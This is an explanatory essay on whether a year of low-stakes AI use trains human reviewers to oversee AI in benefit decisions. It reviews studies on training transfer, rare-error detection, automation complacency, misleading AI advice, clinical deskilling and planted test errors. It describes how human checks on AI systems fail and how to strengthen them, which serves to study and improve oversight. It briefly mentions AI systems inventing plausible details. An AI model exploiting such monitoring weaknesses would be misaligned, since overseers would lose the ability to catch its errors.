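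A Pittsburgh study examined 170 emergency aneurysm repairs by 14 surgeons, in which 38.2% of patients died. The most striking predictor of death was the number of planned aneurysm operations the surgeon did each year, according to the cardiology news site DAIC (2008). This is encouraging for advocates of staging, but 14 surgeons at one centre are a small sample, and those who do many planned repairs may also do more emergency ones. Emergency repairs are harder as well as riskier, since the patient is already bleeding and the surgeon has little time. The planned repairs were also serious operations, with a death rate too high to count as low stakes.

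### Noticing and treating complications

Surgery also differs from oversight because surgeons do the work themselves, while someone who oversees an AI system checks work they didn't do. The closest thing to oversight in surgery happens after the operation, when staff watch the patient, notice problems and decide whether to step in. Researchers measure how well staff do this by the failure-to-rescue rate, which is the share of patients with a serious complication who die of it.

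Annecchiarico and colleagues report that in a French study of 12,333 pancreas operations, the share of patients with major complications who died (failure to rescue) was 18.3% at low-volume hospitals and 11.9% at high-volume ones. In a Dutch audit, major complication rates varied modestly between hospitals, but survival after those complications varied a great deal. At one busy hospital, patients of the less practised surgeons had more leaks from the pancreas but were no more likely to die, presumably because other staff caught the leaks in time.

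Rescuing a patient who gets worse takes much more than one alert person. A nurse has to spot the fever, the hospital has to have rules on whom the nurse should call, and a radiologist has to be available to stop the bleeding. Moving the patient to a better hospital late is a poor substitute. Among 19,938 pancreas patients in France, those transferred after they got worse were much more likely to die, although they were no doubt also among the sickest.

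Even this ability may not carry over from an easier operation to a harder one. When surgeons remove the tail of the pancreas, they usually don't have to join the remaining pancreas to the gut, as they do in a pancreaticoduodenectomy, and fewer patients die. Annecchiarico and colleagues warn that a hospital with much experience with the simpler operation may still lack the ability to rescue patients after the harder one.

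## Training experiments that begin with easy tasks

Training experiments have a comparison group that starts with the hard task, which the liver surgeons who worked up from easy resections to hard ones did not. A psychologist teaching people to use software, plan a mission or fly a simulator can start one group on an easy version and another on the full task, then give both the same test. In most of these experiments mistakes have no consequences for either group, so the difficulty of the practice varies while the stakes stay low. The training is also short compared with a year of reviewing AI output.

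### Why an easy start might help or hurt

The usual argument for starting with easy tasks comes from cognitive load theory, which treats attention as limited. Plott, McDermott and colleagues (2014) explain the theory in *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance*, a report for the US Army Research Institute. The task itself and distractions such as a badly designed screen each use some attention, and the rest is available for learning. A new reviewer with a long claim file may use all their attention finding the claimant's income and have none left to notice what kind of mistake the AI made. A simpler file would leave some attention for that. The theory also predicts that an easy start helps less as people gain experience, because familiar tasks take less attention.

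However, an easy version of a task can be a different task from the hard one. Someone who has only compared summaries with their sources may never have practised considering rules, income and household together. Easy practice also gives people fewer mistakes to learn from.

Making practice more difficult can help or hurt learning. *Training principles to advance expertise* (Healy, Kole and Bourne, 2014) describes an experiment in which people learned to detect targets on a radar screen while doing a second task. They did better on the later test if the second task was relevant to detecting targets, and worse if it was irrelevant. Healy and colleagues recommend practice slightly beyond what a trainee can already do, with extra difficulty only where it exercises the thinking that the real task needs.

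### Protection from errors and practice in parts

Plott and colleagues pooled experiments on several ways of making early practice easier. They expressed most results as transfer ratios, where a figure above 1 indicates a benefit.

| How trainers made early practice easier | Later task | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting trainees from errors | Similar to the training | 1.56 |
| Protecting trainees from errors | More complex | 0.91 |
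| Teaching the parts separately | All later tasks | 0.87 |
| Teaching the parts separately | Parts done at the same time | 0.71 |
| Raising difficulty during training | As difficult as the training | 1.32 |
| Raising difficulty during training | Similar to the training but not the same | 0.70 |
| Raising difficulty during training | Straight after training | 1.39 |
| Raising difficulty during training | After a delay | 0.95 |

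Starting with easy tasks worked best when the later task was similar to the training and came soon after it. In staged deployment, the later task is usually harder, somewhat different, and comes months after the training.

Trainers protected trainees from errors by either locking some features of a computer program until trainees were ready for them or supplying worked examples, which are problems with some or all of the solution filled in. Across 31 studies, people who trained in these ways did about 30% better overall on later tasks. On more complex tasks, the ratio of 0.91 suggests they did slightly worse, but a second measure put the difference close to zero, so it is safer to conclude that these methods gave no benefit.

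Singapore advises giving AI agents access to only a few internal systems, and this restriction works like one of those locks. Reviewers may learn faster with it in place, but they don't learn to handle what it blocks.

One of the Army project's experiments suggests that protecting trainees can also narrow what they look at. Trainees had to choose which unmanned vehicles to send to which areas, a problem with many considerations and no single right answer. Those given a worked example made worse choices than those without one, both during training and afterwards, and later considered fewer pieces of information. Plott and colleagues suspect that the example drew attention to the factors it contained and away from others. A checklist of errors from last year's meeting summaries could likewise draw someone's attention away from other kinds of errors in a benefit decision.

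Another way to simplify a hard job is to practise its parts one at a time. Across 65 comparisons from 22 studies, people who did this performed 13% worse on average than people who practised the whole task. If they later did the parts one after another, separate practice neither helped nor hurt. If they did the parts simultaneously, they performed 29% worse, probably because they had never practised dividing their attention. A method that kept the whole task but told trainees to concentrate on different aspects at different times had a ratio of 1.27.

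By that logic, a department could teach reading an AI decision, judging whether an error matters and correcting it as separate skills, since reviewers do them in sequence. But reviewers who must watch a queue of decisions for odd patterns while reading individual files need to practise both together.

Practising parts of a task can even work better than practising the whole, if the trainer chooses the parts well. Goettl and Shute (1996), in *Analysis of Part-Task Training Using the Backward-Transfer Technique*, describe an experiment on landing aircraft on a carrier. Trainees first practised from 2,000 feet before touchdown, then 4,000, then 6,000. They landed better than people who had spent the same effort practising the full approach. Every stage ended with a landing, so even the easiest included the part that mattered most.

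Goettl and Shute also tested a way to identify which parts of a task are worth teaching. They trained one group on a whole flight-simulator task and then tested it on the component tasks, which it had never practised separately. If the group beat beginners at a component, practising the whole task had presumably exercised that skill. In their first experiment, practising all the components was less effective than practising the whole task. In the second, practising only the critical components worked as well as practising the whole task, but practising only the other components did not.

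A benefits office could borrow this method by giving experienced caseworkers and newcomers the same small exercises, such as spotting an outdated income threshold, noticing a missing document or tracing a sentence to its source. If the experienced caseworkers did much better than the newcomers on the first two but no better on the third, a year of tracing sentences in meeting summaries would look like poor preparation.

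The equipment people practise on may matter as much as which parts of a task they practise. In another of the Army project's experiments, trainees learned to drive a small robot by remote control while spotting vehicles and identifying them as friendly, enemy or neutral. They practised on a simulator and drove the real robot a week later. Practising the parts on the simulator worked as well as practising the whole task there. But one group also practised the parts on the real equipment, including three short drives that took 97 seconds on average. That group had fewer collisions and spent 46% less time on the robot before reaching the required standard. A few sessions with the actual benefits software might similarly help more than several extra months on summaries.

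These pooled figures are less certain than they look. Plott and colleagues treated several comparisons from the same study as independent, which exaggerates the amount of evidence. Their two measures also gave different sizes for some effects. For example, raising difficulty during training had an average ratio of 1.22 but a standardised difference between the groups of only 0.03, which is practically nothing.

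### Moving up on performance or on a timetable

That average combined two ways of deciding when to make training harder. On a fixed timetable, everyone moves up after the same amount of practice, while on an adaptive one, trainees move up when they do well and sometimes back down when they do badly. Plott and colleagues found that adaptive increases produced 36% better transfer than fixed ones, and that fixed increases reduced transfer by 23%.

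This makes sense if people learn at different speeds, because a timetable that suits the average trainee moves some up before they can cope and keeps others on work that no longer teaches them anything. A plan to run a pilot for a year and then extend it is also a fixed timetable, so it could have the same problem.

The advantage of adaptive training over practising the hard task from the start was less clear, so the Army project also tested that. Trainees planned on paper how to send unmanned vehicles to several areas, each with its own goals and expected enemy activity. One group practised only on hard scenarios. Another started with a simple scenario and moved up on a fixed schedule. Two adaptive groups, one starting easy and one starting hard, got harder scenarios after good plans and easier ones after poor plans. Trainees in these groups moved two levels instead of one if they had considered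 especially many or especially few factors.

The group that practised only on hard scenarios did best, and adapting the difficulty brought no benefit. On the second of the later, less familiar problems, the hard-only group made better plans than the fixed-schedule group. It also needed 14% less training time than that group, and 57% and 66% less than the two adaptive groups.

Plott and colleagues caution against giving one experiment as much weight as the pooled studies. But they also say its task was more complex than those in earlier published experiments on rising difficulty, and it resembles reviewing benefit decisions more closely than a simple tracking task does. People had to weigh many facts, and no single cue gave them the answer. For work like that, starting with easy tasks may not save any time.

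Starting with the hard scenarios was safe in this experiment because a bad plan on paper hurt no one. If a department started its reviewers on live benefit decisions, their mistakes could harm claimants. The result therefore undermines the idea that beginners need easy work in order to learn, but the risk of harm is still a good reason to keep them away from live claims.

A follow-up experiment with people who had already taken part in the planning experiment tried to adapt the training to each trainee's mistakes. One group explored a digital planning system and treated errors as a chance to learn. A second group did the same but also got extra exercises on whatever its members had got wrong. The second group later completed fewer tasks they hadn't been taught, and was worse at rerouting vehicles when goals conflicted. Plott and colleagues think the extra exercises made people concentrate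 on single tasks at the expense of learning the whole system. Drilling a reviewer on the kind of error they recently missed could have the same drawback.

Most of the pooled evidence also fits the prediction that experienced people gain less from easier practice, so an easy stage is most useful near its beginning. Healy and colleagues note that extra practice brings diminishing returns once people can do a task. A reviewer who can already catch nearly every error in a meeting summary will probably learn little about oversight from reviewing summaries for many more months.

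### Letting trainees make mistakes

Another possible advantage of low-stakes work is that mistakes do little harm. Error management training deliberately makes use of this. Trainers give people basic information about a program, set them difficult tasks with little guidance and tell them to expect mistakes, typically with instructions such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!"

Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, pooled 24 studies with 2,183 participants. They compared this method with step-by-step instruction and with exploration that came without any encouragement to make errors. The method's average advantage was 0.44 standard deviations, but it varied a great deal with the timing and the type of test:

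| Test | Advantage of error management training, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| During training | Not statistically significant |
| After training | 0.56 |
| Tasks with a familiar kind of solution | 0.20 |
| Tasks that needed a new kind of solution | 0.80 |

If scores follow a normal curve, an advantage of 0.80 means the average person in the error group would beat about 79% of the comparison group, and an advantage of 0.20 means they would beat about 58%. So people who had made mistakes and worked out what went wrong did especially well on new kinds of problems, where protecting people from errors had helped least.

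This advantage did not show in the two groups' work during training. Likewise, a department that reports how accurate its reviewers were during the pilot is measuring performance in training, and the pilot with the fewest errors may not have taught its reviewers the most.

Some of the benefit came from exploring and some from the attitude to errors. The difference was 0.19 when both groups explored but only one heard that errors were useful. This is small, but it took only a few sentences of instruction to produce.

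Keith and Frese expected the method to work only where people could tell that they had made a mistake. They found an advantage of 0.56 where the task gave clear feedback and no reliable advantage where it didn't. The difference between the two sets of studies fell just short of statistical significance, and the people who classified the feedback as clear or unclear often disagreed, so this is suggestive at best. In one study they describe, people learning to search an electronic database got a list of records whatever they typed, and couldn't easily tell whether the list was any good. Those who learned from errors ended up about three-quarters of a standard deviation behind those who had step-by-step instruction.

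Reviewing AI output that nobody else reads may be more like using the database than using a word processor. Planting errors in the output would make the review better training, if someone later told reviewers which errors they had missed.

Almost all of these studies taught computer skills, 21 of them software or database searching, so they may not generalise to oversight. Keith and Frese mention one experiment outside that area, in which firefighters studied stories of past fires. Some read stories in which the officer in charge made mistakes, such as asking for too few resources, and others read only success stories. Those who read about mistakes later identified more problems in new scenarios. Reviewers might learn in the same way from errors that other people missed, including errors they could not be allowed to miss on a live claim.

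### Safe practice of the hard task

Staged deployment usually lowers stakes and difficulty together, but simulation can separate them. A trainee who practices on a realistic copy of a dangerous task faces most of its difficulty, and failing hurts no one. If skill learned this way carries over to real emergencies, then low stakes during practice do not greatly hinder learning, and the doubts about easy practice are about the task being too easy.

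Some of the best evidence comes from a small surgical trial. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 16 surgical trainees to standard training with or without a simulator. The simulator group practised a task from keyhole surgery, cutting or sealing tissue with an electric current, until they reached a standard that experienced surgeons had set on the same machine. Both groups then removed a gallbladder.

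*The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance*, a meta-analysis, reports that the simulator group averaged 1.19 errors and the other group 7.38. The simulator group was also 29% faster. Trainees without simulator practice were five times as likely to injure the gallbladder or burn the wrong tissue. The meta-analysis describes the test as an operation on pig organs, but *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence*, a review, lists it as an operation on a real patient, which fits the trial's title.

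With eight people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The simulator group also got extra practice, so the trial doesn't show that simulation works better than the same number of hours of other training. But the simulator group learned part of a dangerous task where mistakes were harmless, and then made far fewer mistakes than the other group when mistakes could do harm. Each person in the simulator group also trained until they reached the standard, however long that took.

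Simulation is especially useful for emergencies that are too rare to learn from. In shoulder dystocia, a baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head is born, and staff have minutes to free it without injuring the nerves of the arm. They can't practise on easier cases first, because they can't predict which births will go wrong. *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* describes a one-day course on emergencies in labour that Southmead Hospital in Bristol ran from 2000, which included a 30-minute practical session on shoulder dystocia.

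Tim Draycott and colleagues compared births before and after the training. Contemporary Pediatrics (2008) reported that the share of babies injured after shoulder dystocia fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. Staff delivered the baby's rear arm first, one of the recommended ways to free the shoulder, in 19.8% of cases after the training, up from 7.4%. Draycott had been a consultant to the company that makes the birthing simulator.

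This kind of comparison can mislead because hospitals change in other ways over the years. Trained staff may also diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the injury rate among diagnosed cases even if just as many babies got hurt. In another study, *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* (2011), nerve injuries fell from 30% to 10.67% of shoulder dystocia cases after staff training. They also fell from 0.40% to 0.14% of all vaginal births, which a change in diagnosis can't explain. Mothers' body mass index and babies' weights had also fallen slightly, which would have made births easier, but in the researchers' analysis only the training remained associated with fewer injuries.

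Even a realistic rehearsal can prepare people too narrowly. Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented just as they had practised them. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

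The aircraft, the stakes and the correct responses had not changed, but in training the pilots had always known which emergency was coming. They had practised the response but not recognising when it was needed, which is the weakness Charney and Reder suspected. Casner's advice was to "Change it up and sometimes take them by surprise."

In a 2018 interview with PsyPost, Landman, who has studied how airline pilots respond to a surprise stall, calls skills learned in scripted scenarios "brittle". A surprised pilot must first work out what is happening, which a predictable drill never requires, and fright can make this harder. In a 2026 simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, stronger startle responses were associated with slower reactions to a second task.

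AI reviewers who are told that a test batch contains ten errors know to be suspicious, but nobody warns them during ordinary work. Pilots are in much the same position when an engine failure is on the training schedule.

### When to move up and what to practise first

A benefits office that acted on these experiments would let reviewers practise on closed claims before live ones. The office already knows the right answer in many of these cases, or can ask an experienced caseworker to work it out. The AI system could draft decisions on these claims, and an examiner could add errors that the system hadn't made. No claimant would lose money, and the reviewers would still have to apply the real rules to messy files.

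Reviewers could move up when they reached a standard on those files, as the trainee surgeons did on the simulator. Suppose experienced caseworkers catch 40 of 50 planted errors. A reviewer who catches 41 after six weeks on meeting summaries is probably ready, but one who catches 33 isn't, even after a year. The office should test reviewers again a month or two later, since the benefit of gradually harder training had disappeared in delayed tests. It also shouldn't let reviewers decide how much to practice. Plott and colleagues found that trainees who controlled how much practice or feedback they got did worse on later tasks.

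The planted errors need to vary. An outdated income threshold could appear in the calculation in one file, in the letter to the claimant in another, and in a third only as a payment that is slightly too high. Some batches should contain no planted errors and others several, and reviewers shouldn't be told which. But the variety has to stay close to the real work. Healy and colleagues report that people who practised reaching many targets with one faulty computer mouse got better at reaching new targets with it, but practice with several differently faulty mice didn't prepare people for another one. So rotating reviewers through unrelated AI tools might teach them less than it seems to.

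Reviewers should practise the whole job, including the parts that rarely come up. They would find a faulty batch, decide whether it is serious enough to halt payments, call the manager who can authorise the halt and use the actual controls. A trainer could ask them to concentrate on legal errors one week and missing evidence the next, while still doing everything else. This resembles the varied-emphasis training that worked well in the Army's pooled studies.

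During the first year of low-risk use, staff can record how the AI system misreads dates, confuses people or fills gaps with plausible inventions. The examiner can then plant similar errors in the benefit files used for practice. But the examiner can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, so reviewers may catch them all and still miss one that the system makes only on live claims. They would therefore need close supervision at first, even after passing.

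All this costs more than letting people learn on meeting summaries. Goettl and Shute point out that less effective training can still be worthwhile if it is much safer or cheaper than the real task. Practising on summaries is safer than practising on live benefit decisions but no safer than practising on closed files, so the only remaining advantage of summaries as training is that the office needs someone to check them anyway.

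## What happens to people who supervise mostly reliable systems

Reviewers who pass their training tests go on to ordinary files. Over the next year they will read thousands of sound decisions by the AI system and very few with a serious mistake. Experiments with people who searched X-rays, monitored simulated aircraft or looked for growths in the bowel suggest that this experience may not make reviewers much better at catching serious mistakes, and that some people get worse.

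### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search images of artificial baggage for targets. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets they missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of cancer screening. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain what an overseer is looking for.

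Volunteers in a dull experiment may get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" button. Radiologists have better reasons to look carefully, so *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested them at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large American hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that an inserted case was out of place. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was an experiment.

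The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. Of the 15 cancers the group had missed at work, all six radiologists found seven in the laboratory, and at least one found each of the other eight. So the cancers were visible to people with this training. But the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, and only one radiologist read each inserted case in the clinic. Evans and Wolfe's team could not isolate the effect of prevalence by raising it in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer.

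Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. People wanted more evidence before reporting a rare target, and this threshold, called the criterion, shifted towards "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations. They could apparently still tell cases with a target from cases without one, as this ability, called sensitivity, changed by 0.13, which could be chance.

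Expertise made no significant difference to the size of the shift, which counts against the idea that experience cures it. The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, since small studies reported the largest effects, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data for inclusion. But the direction of the shift was very consistent.

The shift was almost a standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every case on whether they had been right. This complicates the idea that quick, accurate feedback makes a setting good for learning. When errors are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and people become too ready to conclude that. Reviewers of meeting summaries get a lot of this feedback. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks shift the other way and count increasingly mild cases as targets, so a reviewer who hears nothing back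 might begin to flag harmless wording.

### Ten thousand decisions at two error rates

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 benefit decisions a year, or 50 a day for 200 working days. If 5% contain a serious error, there are 500 to find. If 0.1% do, there are ten, about one every four weeks. Suppose also that the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the sound decisions. The table uses the two miss rates from the mammogram study, although the radiologists had those rates at 50% and 1% prevalence.

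| | 5% contain an error | 0.1% contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 decisions | 500 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 12% | 30% |
| Errors missed | 60 | 3 |
| Errors caught | 440 | 7 |
| Sound decisions wrongly flagged | 190 | 200 |

Claimants are much better off with the more reliable system, because three errors get past the reviewer instead of 60. The higher miss rate accounts for about two of those three, since a reviewer who still missed 12% would let through 1.2 on average. But if each missed error does 20 times as much harm in the new use, the three do as much harm as the 60 did.

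The reviewer's own position changes more. With the less reliable system, 440 of 630 flags are correct, but with the more reliable one only 7 of 207 are, so a manager who receives a flag can then expect it to be a false alarm. This gives the reviewer a good reason to want more evidence before flagging anything, which is the shift that Caruso and colleagues measured. The reviewer also gets very little practice, since a year's work on 10,000 files provides only seven errors to learn from. That matters if people learn to catch errors mainly by catching them.

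People can also miss rare kinds of error even when errors are common overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A benefits reviewer who finds a wrong date every day may still miss a misapplied rule about shared custody if that error comes up only twice a year.

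In experiments by Wolfe and others, a short burst of cases with many targets and with feedback made people readier to report targets once they were rare again. Reviewers who have spent a year with an error-prone summarising system may therefore start on benefit decisions expecting to find mistakes, while those who have worked with an excellent one may expect none. The error-prone system would then be better preparation, although nobody has shown that this readiness lasts for months.

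### Complacency about a machine that behaves consistently

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, because the system has usually been right. Unlike the low-prevalence effect, complacency can occur even when the system fails often.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults work on a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, some of which the computer missed. The experimenters told participants that the computer wasn't fully reliable and that they should catch whatever it missed.

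For half the people, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and nine for the others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the alternating computer soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of those with the constant one stayed low. Both groups had been good at the task when they did it by hand.

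The constant computer's level of reliability made no significant difference. People who had to catch seven malfunctions every ten minutes did about as badly as people who had to catch two, so the rarity of malfunctions can't explain the result. Parasuraman and colleagues think that people who work with a machine that always behaves the same way form a fixed idea of it early and stop questioning it. When the experimenters switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, the people used to constant reliability improved but didn't catch up with the other group.

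*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. After about 20 minutes, a gap opened in how well people detected failures, depending on whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. But people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently in both cases. In these experiments, therefore, people became complacent only when other work competed for their attention.

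That condition is easy to meet in an office. A caseworker who approves AI decisions between phone calls is like the participants who also had to steer and manage fuel. A colleague with nothing else to do is more like those who only watched the gauges, at least until boredom sets in, which a 30-minute session is too short to test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people who use AI agents for their own work must also supervise them, and that many stop closely reading what they approve.

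### Wrong advice can mislead people who are paying attention

An overseer can make a mistake without being bored or complacent. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each read ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They rated some cases without AI help. For others, they saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, a chart on which AI had marked the relevant readings, or both.

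The researchers measured how well people distinguished emergencies from other cases. People did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean that people rated emergencies no higher than other cases on average, and a fall of 120% would mean that they worried more about the patients who were safe.

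These were often cases that the participants handled easily on their own. Although the nurses and the algorithm had different weaknesses, bad predictions made the nurses worse at cases they were otherwise good at. Showing the marked chart beside the prediction didn't significantly change the result, so giving reviewers the evidence alongside the AI's conclusion may not be enough to keep them from being misled.

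The researchers think the AI's prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They don't think participants were lazy or knowingly left the decision to the AI. Each participant saw only ten cases, so months of good advice can't have built up their trust. A year of low-stakes supervision can't be the cause of such a weakness, but it may not correct it. They say neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI mistake.

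That is some of the most direct evidence against the competence claim, but it has limits. Nearly all participants were students, and 12 nurses are too few to show how experienced staff differ. The largest falls come from the most misleading predictions, which may be uncommon in practice. A reviewer who had spent months with one system and learned where it goes wrong would also have knowledge that a nurse who used a tool for only ten cases lacks.

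### Whether people lose the skill the machine has taken over

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Mitchell and colleagues trace the worry about deskilling to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The best-known test of deskilling with modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor still has to notice any it misses.

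*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to allow time for doctors to get used to AI.

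Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

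The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjustment for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). The doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, but there were only about 49 advanced adenomas before and 41 after, too few to rule out a meaningful difference.

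The most serious objection is that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier, rather than because they had lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall, because doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. This study was the only direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI that the review found.

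A prospective trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, has since followed up the question by measuring how often doctors with different levels of experience found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. According to the trial's report, there is still little evidence on whether such AI improves doctors' skills or erodes them. The three-month Polish finding is therefore an early warning, and a department shouldn't assume that its own reviewers will lose a fifth of their ability.

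If deskilling happens, normal performance figures can hide it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which the share of patients found to have adenomas was 8.1 percentage points higher when doctors used AI, though later studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on that benefit. A hospital that counts adenomas only when the AI is on could see its figures improve while its doctors get worse at finding what the AI misses.

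The equivalent risk in a benefits office depends on what reviewers did before. An experienced caseworker who stops working out entitlements and only approves them may slowly forget the rules. Someone who used to review meeting summaries starts without knowing the rules well, and may never learn them because the AI system does the part of the work that teaches the rules.

### Whether higher stakes keep people alert

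None of the experiments above kept the task the same and changed only the consequences of an error, so they don't show whether reviewers would pay more attention and avoid these problems when people's income depends on it. The radiologists' results come close to a test, because the stakes were higher at work than in the laboratory, but cancer was rarer. At work, the radiologists believed they were reading a real patient's mammogram, while in the laboratory they knew that nobody's treatment depended on their answer. They missed more cancers at work.

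People do respond to the consequences of their errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. A small reward in a laboratory isn't much like the fear of harming someone, so this doesn't show that prevalence would also outweigh high stakes.

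There is less evidence about how stakes affect complacency. Nothing depended on the gauges in the flight simulation, and people might watch them more closely in a real aircraft. The Polish doctors were looking for growths that can become cancer, so if AI did weaken their unaided detection, the seriousness of the work didn't prevent it. The nurses' ratings of past cases affected no patient, so it's unclear whether they would have questioned a bad prediction more at a bedside.

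Higher stakes can still matter indirectly, by changing which system an organisation chooses and how it staffs the review. A department will normally want a more accurate AI system for benefits than for meeting summaries. If it gets one, errors will be rarer and the system more consistent, and people miss a larger share of errors under those conditions. But the department may also give its benefits reviewers no other duties. In the simulator, people with no other task did about as well with constant reliability as with varying reliability. A manager could do more to keep reviewers alert by removing their other duties than by reminding them how much depends on their work.

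### Planting errors among the real cases

Many countries already require airports to use one remedy, threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the US, screeners who fall below a set standard in a month must take more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones.

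In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. One real display in ten contained a T. When the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and showed people where it was after each answer, people found more of the Ts in the real displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, whereas an earlier version of the method had increased them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and that only this earlier version, which used bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped.

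But the benefit was narrow. Becker and colleagues then had 160 students look for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, people got better at finding Ts but not Os, and vice versa. A third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 people when 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. Planting raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, but they looked at no more letters before giving up. Instead, they looked earlier at letters that resembled the target they had met most often.

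People thus seem to learn from planted errors where to look, but not to search more thoroughly. If an examiner plants only outdated income thresholds, reviewers will probably get better at finding those. This doesn't help them find serious errors of a kind that nobody has planted, and they could even miss more of these because they spend their time checking the familiar places. This is another reason to vary the planted errors.

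They also need to be numerous. In a final experiment, Becker and colleagues found that planted targets help mainly because they make targets seem more common, and not because of the feedback alone. In the invented benefits office with ten errors in 10,000 decisions, an examiner would have to add about 516 bad files to bring the share up to 5%:

(10 + 516) ÷ (10,000 + 516) = 0.05

At 50 files a day, that adds about ten days of work a year for each reviewer, which an office might well accept for benefit decisions. The office must also keep planted decisions from reaching claimants. Evans and colleagues had to invent names and records for every inserted mammogram and block it from the official reporting system, a process they describe as challenging.

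An office could have two people check each decision instead of planting errors. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cancers did no better than having two people screen each case. But Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double checking reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. Planted errors at least let the office keep measuring how many mistakes its reviewers miss, which it can't do with real decisions if nobody knows which ones are wrong.

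### Working without the machine and varying its reliability

Another remedy is to hand the task back to people from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, again used a flight simulation in which a computer monitored the engine gauges. Everyone was poor at noticing the computer's failures during the first 40 minutes. One group then had to monitor the gauges themselves for ten minutes, while in another group only the people who had been doing badly had to. After the computer took over again, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than before.

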